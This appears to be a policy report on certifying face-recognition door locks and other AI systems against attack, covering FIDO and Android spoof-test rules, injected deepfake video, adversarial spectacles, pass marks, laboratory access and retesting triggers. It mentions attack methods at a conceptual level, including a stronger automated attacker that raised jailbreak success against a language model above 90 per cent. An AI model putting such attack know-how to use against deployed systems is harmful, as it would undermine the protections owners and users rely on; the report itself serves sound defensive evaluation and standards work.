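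Google combines the results less strictly than FIDO does. If a sensor accepts one Level B species 40 per cent of the time and each of nine other species 3 per cent of the time, the average over equal numbers of tries is 6.7 per cent. The sensor can then qualify for Class 3, but it would fail at every level of FIDO certification. Google strongly recommends a limit of 7 per cent for each species in Class 3 but does not require it.

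The two schemes also calculate the success rate of attacks differently. FIDO counts a try in which the sensor captures no usable data as a failed attack, while Google excludes it. If a sensor accepts 10 of 150 fakes and captures nothing usable from another 50, the rate is 6.7 per cent by FIDO's method and 10 per cent by Google's.

Critics argued in 2023 that the limit for Google's top class should be closer to 1 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. Their argument is reasonable because the class protects payments. But to show a rate below 1 per cent, a laboratory would need about 300 tries per species without a success, twice as many as FIDO requires. Google recommends a margin of error of 5 points, so a sensor measured at 7 per cent could have a true rate of 12 per cent.

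### How well detection works

The broadest independent evidence comes from NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which tested 82 prototype programs from 45 developers on stored pictures and videos of fakes. Several developers' programs detected printed photos, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well. Every program had high error rates on other kinds of fake, even though all the kinds were publicly known and the developers could have prepared for them.

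Silicone masks belong to FIDO's Level C, so a fake that is hard to make is not always hard to detect. FIDO's levels are useful for deciding which attackers a product should resist, but a laboratory that tests only cheap fakes can't assume they are the easiest to detect. Ngan and colleagues did not test sensors that use depth or infrared light, which may detect fakes better.

Schuckers (2025), an editor of FIDO's requirements, called detection "still not a solved problem", while another specialist, Allgrove, considers it "fairly mature" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Fraud evolved: Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, February 2026). The NIST results give some support to both views, since detection was good for several common fakes and poor for others.

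There is little public evidence on how often certified sensors are fooled after they go on sale. The test laboratory iBeta's public list, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, gives each product's version, test level and date, but has no column for later failures. One app received separate letters for its Android and iPhone versions, which is good practice because ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

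### Injected video

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recording or deepfake into the system as if the camera had just taken it. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover this, because its scope ends at the sensor. Injection is also easier to repeat than holding a mask up to each camera, because an attacker who has found a way to insert false data can do so on a large scale, as experts explain in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

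In July 2026, the European specification CEN/TS 18099 was the only one in operation for testing resistance to injection attacks. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development. Its drafters are discussing a minimum list of attack methods, and the standard will probably also include a difficulty score for each attack. NIST now includes injection detection in its digital identity rules, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

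One defence is to set a challenge the attacker cannot predict, such as shining coloured lights on the face in random order and checking the reflections. Android sensors in Classes 2 and 3 must also keep out false data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. FIDO requires makers of selfie-checking software to document their protections, but the evidence is weak because the laboratory checks only the documents and nobody tries to break in.

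The method of judging results also changes. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Hughes says that biometric testers take a statistical approach, while IT security testers ask, "did I get in or not?" The second approach suits injection attacks better because once an attacker has found a reliable way past the camera, an average over earlier failed attempts is of little use to the owner.

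### The full set of tests for the door lock

A lock standard could combine FIDO's strictest figures with the spectacles test and an injection test. The limit per resident is illustrative.

| Test | Scale | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents refused | 245 people, ten tries each | Under 5% |
| Strangers who make no effort | Comparisons between the same 245 people | Under 0.01% |
| Ordinary fakes | 14 species, 15 residents, ten tries each | At most 10 of 150 for any species, and 2 of 10 for any resident's fake |
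| Printed spectacles | 59 strangers, ten tries each | Nobody gets in |
| Injection | Specialists with several locks and a fixed number of days | The lock stays shut |

The printed spectacles need their own test because a face lock could pass both FIDO's and Android's tests and still open for a stranger wearing them. Wearing them fits ISO/IEC's definition of a presentation attack, since the wearer means to interfere with recognition. But an attacker who designs them from the model's parameters would probably count as an expert, which would put the attack in Level C, a level FIDO does not test. Android's face test mainly covers copies of the target's face. Google concedes that patterns which do not copy the face are outside the test's scope and could plausibly work in future.

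If the lock switches from an ordinary camera by day to an infrared one at night, the laboratory should run the tests on both. A photo on a phone screen may not show up in infrared, while a printed photo may open the lock after some editing.

FIDO's scheme also partly helps a supplier that sells one face reader to many lock makers. The supplier can have the reader certified separately and list the permitted ways of building it in, such as behind glass of different thicknesses, and the laboratory tests a range of them. The lock maker would still have to test the parts it adds, including the limit on tries and the fallback code. In Europe, some of these requirements could fit in CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), the final draft of a specification for face-recognition products.

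### What carries over to other models

Much of the procedure would work for other models. A laboratory testing a language model or a traffic-sign reader can report each type of attack separately, look for the weakest point before it starts counting, and show that its attacks work on an undefended model. The body in charge can add new attacks to the list without changing the pass mark, as FIDO did with deepfakes.

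The pass marks themselves are not suitable for language models. A limit of 7 per cent is tolerable for a sensor only because somebody has to make each fake and hold it up, and the device can stop accepting attempts after a few tries. An attacker can send a language model many reworded messages with almost no effort, so a limit of 7 per cent per message would offer little protection. A sensor also makes only one kind of decision, whereas an agent with access to email and files can do many kinds of harm.

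The idea of a species also works less well when the attacker can compute gradients. A recipe for a paper mask produces much the same mask for any lock, but a recipe for adversarial spectacles produces a different pattern for each model, and a better one if the attacker has more computing time. The standard would therefore have to specify how to search for the pattern as well as the recipe. Biometric testers have mostly avoided this problem by leaving gradient-based attacks out. Injection makes the problem harder to avoid, because an attacker who bypasses the camera can change individual pixels, as AutoAttack does. A low acceptance rate for masks and photographs is then poor evidence that the lock will stay shut.

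## Should a standard fix a benchmark and a pass mark, and when must a model be tested again?

A standard for one kind of product, such as a face-recognition lock, should specify the attacks to test against and fix a pass mark, but a general standard for all AI systems should not, because no single pass mark suits both a lock and a medical scanner. Any fixed test also needs a version number and an expiry date, since a better attack can make an unchanged model insecure.

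### The case for a fixed test

If each maker chooses its own test, buyers cannot compare the results, even when every report is honest. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without shared methods, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have little basis for comparing products.

A maker could also choose the test on which its product does best. Suppose a weak lock has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one of five reasonable tests, and the results are independent. A maker who runs all five and reports only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of reporting a pass. Real tests of the same lock would agree more often, so the advantage would be smaller. But requiring the maker to justify its choice would not remove the advantage, because the maker can find a justification after seeing the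 results.

Makers gain legal certainty from a fixed test. A lock maker that has passed a numbered test can show the result to an authority or a court, while one that chose its own method has to defend each choice. Similarly, Bisconti and Galisai write that if the annex linking each clause of a harmonised standard to the law does so vaguely, the presumption of conformity is weak and the risk of litigation grows.

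ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, describes software that repeatedly compares a system's results with thresholds. ETSI writes that this method works much better when harmonised standards supply precise requirements, which could include test procedures and numerical thresholds. The draft standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, has only part of a page on acceptance criteria, so makers will probably have to set most of the thresholds themselves.

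### The case for justifying each choice

CEN and CENELEC explain in the introduction to that draft that providers may justify alternative measures because techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system. They also aim for protection "in line with the state of the art", which changes as research advances. A standard that named one attack from 2026 would not reflect later advances until the committee revised it.

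The right threshold also depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should exclude some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Bisconti and Galisai add that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

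These arguments are convincing against a single figure for all AI systems but much weaker against a figure for front-door locks, because drafters know what the camera sees, what a burglar wants and what happens if the door opens. FIDO and Google already set numerical limits for biometric sensors.

Both papers propose standards in layers. In Bisconti and Galisai's version, the general standard defines families of tests and the form of the evidence, and standards for particular sectors set their own thresholds. A hospital standard could then set a minimum sensitivity for a diagnostic model, and a railway standard could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could reuse their tools and experience across sectors.

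Tamponi and colleagues would add a public repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, to which providers could propose new methods. This would keep the available tests current, but the new methods would be informative, meaning that nobody would have to use them, and a provider could still pick the easiest. An organisation would therefore have to decide which attacks in the repository become compulsory for a given product.

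### Objections to a pass mark

Attacks improve faster than standards committees work. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, the attack success rate against an unchanged Claude Opus 5 rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. This is the best argument against a permanent benchmark, but having no benchmark is not clearly better, because makers who choose their own attacks can also choose old ones. Drafters can keep a benchmark current by replacing its attacks on a fixed schedule.

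Another objection is that makers will train their models to pass the test. This is a serious problem with a fixed list of questions, because a language model can learn the expected answers. It is less serious with an attack like AutoAttack, which computes new altered pictures for each model, so there are no answers to memorise. A maker can still build a defence that stops only that particular search. Developers have done this with gradient masking, often without meaning to. A tester might expose such a defence by designing an attack against it, but secret questions would not.

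The best models might also fail any mark strict enough to matter. On small photographs, the leading model in RobustBench's tables resists attack on less than 74 per cent of pictures, so a pass mark of 95 per cent would reject every model listed. Drafters might then lower the mark until some products passed, basing it on what the market sells instead of what households need. It would be better to keep the mark and apply it to the whole lock. If the model fell short, the maker could require a code as well as a face, and the lock could still pass.

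When nobody yet knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, in which the provider gradually exposes more people to the system and watches for early signs of trouble. This works well for accidents, which happen at a similar rate from the start. It is less reliable for attacks, because a burglar has little reason to study a lock that is on only 200 doors. A first year with few attacks would therefore be weak evidence about the tenth, when the lock is on a million doors.

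Finally, buyers may mistake a pass for a guarantee. CEN and CENELEC state in the introduction to prEN 18282 that they give no guarantee, but few lock buyers will read it. The grades for lock cylinders largely avoid this problem, because each grade refers to a number of minutes of drilling, which implies that the cylinder will eventually fail. A certificate for a face lock could likewise state the attacker's equipment, the time allowed and the date. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers also publish which functions were tested, which interactions have not yet been tested, and when they plan to test them.

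### How to keep a fixed test current

The simplest remedy is to move the attacks from the standard's text to a separate suite with numbered versions. The standard must then specify which version applies. Under ETSI's published rule, a reference to a specific version covers only that version, while a reference without a version covers the latest one, including amendments.

If a standard names version 3 of a benchmark, laboratories must keep using it after version 4 appears, until the committee amends the text. If it names no version, the requirement can change while a maker is halfway through a test. In a harmonised standard, leaving the version open would also mean that the Commission gives legal effect to attacks that did not exist when it reviewed the text. A workable compromise is to apply the version in force on the day testing begins, publish each new version six months ahead, and limit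 in the standard what a new version may change. For example, a new version could add attacks but not raise the pass mark.

An expiry date can apply to the test suite or to the certificate. When a suite expires, laboratories stop using it for new products. When a certificate expires, the maker has to have the product tested again or stop advertising the result. Neither protects people who have already installed the lock, which may stay in use for fifteen years. The standard would also have to require the maker, when a new attack succeeds, to update installed locks or tell owners to switch on the code.

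Secret test items work best for language models, whose test suite could include hidden scenarios. For the lock, the laboratory could keep its volunteers' faces and the shapes of its spectacle frames secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a maker to challenge a result, so the laboratory should show the maker every attack that succeeded. It then has to retire those items. Outside experts should also inspect the secret part of the test, because nobody else can judge its quality.

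Levels of attacker effort help when one pass mark would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. A set of levels for the spectacles attack might look like this:

| Level (illustrative) | What the attacker has | Time to design each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterns that somebody else has published | None |
| 2 | An identical lock to practise on | Two working days |
| 3 | An identical lock and the model's parameters | Two working days |
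| 4 | The same, with specialist equipment | Four weeks |

Buyers can understand such levels, and a regulator could demand level 3 for front doors and level 1 for a garden shed. But the levels are less stable than a rating based on minutes of drilling. Once somebody publishes software that designs the spectacles automatically, an attack that took two days of skilled work takes an hour. The body in charge of the suite would have to review the levels whenever it issues a new version, and an unchanged lock could lose a level.

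Adaptive testing by a specialist is the best protection against a maker who has prepared for the suite, but it makes results harder to compare because one specialist may be better than another. A standard can limit this problem by using the suite to compare products and the specialist only to reject them. If the specialist opens the lock and can repeat the attack in front of a witness, the lock fails whatever its score. If the specialist finds nothing in ten working days, the lock keeps its score and the report records the length of the search.

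A standard could also require suppliers to report a score without setting a threshold. This suits a supplier that sells a face-recognition model to lock makers, who have engineers to interpret the figures and know what else the lock will contain. It works poorly for household buyers, who cannot tell whether an attack success rate of 4 per cent is good. Bisconti and Galisai want reported scores to include the uncertainty and the conditions under which the figures hold.

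### Who tests, and with what access

TS 104 008 provides three ways to assess conformity. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records whether the system conforms. In third-party assessment, an outside body decides whether the system conforms. In certification, an accredited body issues a certificate that it can later revoke.

In all three routes, the provider generates the evidence. ETSI requires the outside party to judge that evidence, but to verify or accept the choice of metrics and thresholds only "where applicable". That may be enough for checking error rates or response times. To test resistance to attack, however, the outside body has to carry out the attack itself, because a provider can run a weak attack and truthfully report an excellent score.

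| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the product and can test every version | Gains from a pass |
| Independent laboratory | Can compare many products | Depends on the maker for access, and usually for payment |
| Public authority | Can buy locks in a shop without warning | Can test only a few products |

These testers can share the work. The maker could run the automated attacks on every version, the laboratory could do the full test before the lock goes on sale, and the authority could repeat part of it on locks bought at random. Bisconti and Galisai want adversarial tests to come from teams that are organisationally independent of the developers. A separate department of the same company could meet that condition, so for a lock it should be the minimum for the maker's own tests, and the laboratory should still test the lock.

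The laboratory should normally have white-box access. A burglar who buys the lock may be able to extract or copy the model, so makers cannot assume that its parameters will stay hidden. White-box testing also takes less effort, because the tester can follow the gradient. A black-box test is still a useful addition, since many more people can carry out an attack that works without the parameters.

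A supplier may refuse to hand over parameters that took years to develop. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply evaluation containers, software packages in which an outsider can rerun the tests. The laboratory could attack the model inside the container at the supplier's premises. It would have to confirm that the container holds the model customers receive, by comparing the model's digital fingerprint with that of the model in a lock bought from a shop. It should also check that the container returns usable gradients, because faulty gradients would make the model look robust.

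Laboratories need to show that they can find weaknesses, which is harder to prove than that they can follow a procedure. An accreditation body could send each laboratory a series of locks, some with known weaknesses, without saying which. If a laboratory finds the weakness in 29 out of 29 weak locks, we can be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 90 per cent of weaknesses of that kind. If it finds ten out of ten, we can be equally confident only that it finds at least 74 per cent. The weaknesses should vary in difficulty and change from year to year, or the laboratories will also learn to pass their test.

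Two good laboratories may get different figures because an attack with random starting points gives slightly different results each time. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as stable results rather than identical outputs. They propose that laboratories fix the random settings for a baseline measurement, then vary them in a controlled way and report how much the results differ between runs and between types of hardware. If robust accuracy varies by two points between runs, a product scoring half a point above the pass mark has not clearly passed.

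EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security, needs its own conformity test. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, titled *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI lists the specification as useful background and does not require it for conformance.

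If the drafters follow ETSI's tests for consumer devices, a laboratory will check the maker's declaration against the product. That method would suit the provisions on records, file fingerprints and query limits, but it would suit the provision that systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks" only if the drafters also specified the attacks and how much effort to put into them.

### When a model must be tested again

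An old test result can become unreliable if the maker changes the product, somebody discovers a new attack, or the product's surroundings change, for example when a household fits a brighter porch lamp. Most rules on retesting focus on changes to the product.

Under EN 304 223, developers and operators must analyse threats again whenever they introduce or change a setting. A lock maker who lowers the match score needed to open the door must therefore consider how this could help a burglar, but that provision does not require anyone to repeat the attack test. According to the summary in Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations should also treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. A standard for locks would have to define "major" by an update's effect, not its size, because a small file can completely change a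 model's behaviour.

prEN 18282, drafted by CEN and CENELEC, covers the triggers for testing in a sub-clause of about a page, headed "Life cycle triggers". The heading fits retraining and deployment, which are stages in a system's life, but not the publication of a new attack. Unless the drafters mention new attacks separately, a provider could argue that a system it has not changed needs no new test.

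Repeating everything after every change would be too expensive, as Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge. They propose that standards separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs a periodic test, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. The provider should write down the rule for this in advance. For the lock, such a rule might be:

| Event (illustrative) | Repeat the digital attack? | Repeat the spectacles test? |
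|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | Yes | Yes |
| The maker lowers the match threshold | Yes | Yes |
| The maker moves the model to a less precise chip | Yes | If the digital result gets worse |
| The maker fits a different camera | No | Yes |
| The maker redesigns the app without touching recognition or the code | No | No |
| The suite gains a new attack | Yes, with that attack | If the digital attack succeeds |

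The digital attack takes a few hours of computing, while designing 59 pairs of spectacles takes 118 working days. If every retrained model had to wait for the spectacles test, makers would put off security updates, and owners would keep a model with a known weakness for months. Makers should therefore be allowed to release an urgent fix after the digital attack, provided the spectacles test follows by a fixed date. The laboratory can also test the new model with the old spectacles in a day. If any pair opens the door, the update fails immediately. If none does, this is only weak evidence that the update is secure, because the patterns were designed for a different model.

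### Continuous assessment under TS 104 008

ETSI wants to make such checks largely automatic. In its announcement of TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing through updates and retraining. ETSI does not claim that the AI Act requires the method, but expects future harmonised standards to require something like it. A lock maker would go through six steps:

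1. Scoping: the maker collects every requirement that applies to the lock. If two conflict, law comes before harmonised standards, and these come before industry practice and company policy.
2. Operationalisation: the maker links each requirement to a risk, a metric, a threshold and a way of measuring, in a file that software can read. It has to justify each threshold by the intended use, state how often to measure, and describe known sources of uncertainty.
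3. Gathering evidence: software collects logs, model files and test results.
4. Analysis: software compares the results with the thresholds and lists every failure.
5. Reporting: the maker issues a report with the lock's current status and links to the evidence.
6. Follow-up: the maker corrects any failure, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The maker does the first two steps once and revises them after significant changes. The other four form a loop that starts again on a schedule, whenever the maker deploys a new model, or in response to a warning such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

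ETSI gives two invented examples. In one, an assistant drafts replies for a customer support team and must not reveal personal data. Software scans its logs and outputs every week and after each deployment. The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold is 0.5 per cent because scanning tools raise false alarms and the engineers considered this level of risk acceptable. The assistant scores 0.3 per cent and passes.

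The example shows that the result depends heavily on who sets the threshold. A rate of 0.3 per cent means that 30 of 10,000 outputs had apparent leaks. If the scanner raised no false alarms but missed half the real leaks, the true rate would be 0.6 per cent, and the assistant should have failed. ETSI requires providers to describe such uncertainty, but the example compares 0.3 per cent with the 0.5 per cent threshold without allowing for it.

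In the other example, a model forecasts sales for an online shop. Each day, software calculates an index of how far current data have moved from the training data, with a limit of 0.20. When the index reaches 0.27, the model's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain it. Eight days may be tolerable for a sales forecast, but a front-door lock would need an immediate fallback, such as requiring the code.

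The method allows nested assessments, in which a maker's software automatically reads its suppliers' assessment results. This would most benefit companies that build on other companies' models. If twenty lock makers use the same face-recognition model and it fails against a new attack, they could all learn this the same day. A certification body could read the same data and suspend certificates, an arrangement that ETSI calls a "living certificate".

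Continuous assessment is less suited to discovering new attacks. If a researcher finds a pattern that opens the lock, the maker's logs will show nothing unusual until a burglar uses it, and possibly not even then, because the lock records a successful match. The software will keep running the old attacks and reporting a pass, so a new round must start when a new version of the suite is published. Software also can't carry out the physical test, in which 59 people wear printed spectacles, so a lock maker could automate the digital attack but would still need the laboratory.

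### A model clause for the door lock

The illustrative clause below adds these points to the earlier spectacles test. It does not come from any published standard, the suite is invented, and the figures are examples that a committee would have to justify. The clause adds ten days of a specialist's work in case a maker has prepared for the suite. Together with the spectacles, this brings the design work to 128 working days, which is reasonable for a lock sold in large numbers but a heavy cost for a small maker. Several small makers could share the cost by using the same certified face reader.

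| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The attacker is a stranger who knows the model's parameters, owns an identical lock and may spend two working days designing each pair of spectacles. The frames may cover up to 10 per cent of the face. |
| Requirement | The lock shall not open for the attacker. |
| Suite | The laboratory shall use the suite version in force on the day testing begins, for example "Face Lock Suite 2027-1". A specialist shall spend ten more working days on attacks against this lock's own defences. |
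| Conditions | The laboratory shall first try every listed combination of distance, angle and lighting with a separate group of people. It shall then run the main test in the combination that most favours the attacker. |
| Sample | The laboratory shall recruit 59 strangers, enrol a different resident for each, and confirm that the lock rejects each stranger without spectacles. Each stranger then has ten tries. At least three teams shall design the spectacles. |
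| Pass mark | The lock passes if it opens for none of the 59 and the specialist cannot open it. The result is valid only if the same attack opens a reference lock with a known weakness. |
| Tester | The tester shall be an independent laboratory that has found the weakness in 29 out of 29 weak locks in a blind trial within the past two years. The supplier shall give it access to the parameters. The laboratory shall check that locks bought from a shop contain the same model. |
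| Retest | The maker shall have the lock tested again after any change to the model, match threshold, camera or chip, when a new attack in the suite succeeds digitally, and in any case after 24 months. It may release an urgent security update after the digital attack alone, if the full test follows within 90 days. |
| Certificate | The certificate shall state the attacker's knowledge and time, the suite version, the test date, the result "0 of 59" and the expiry date. |
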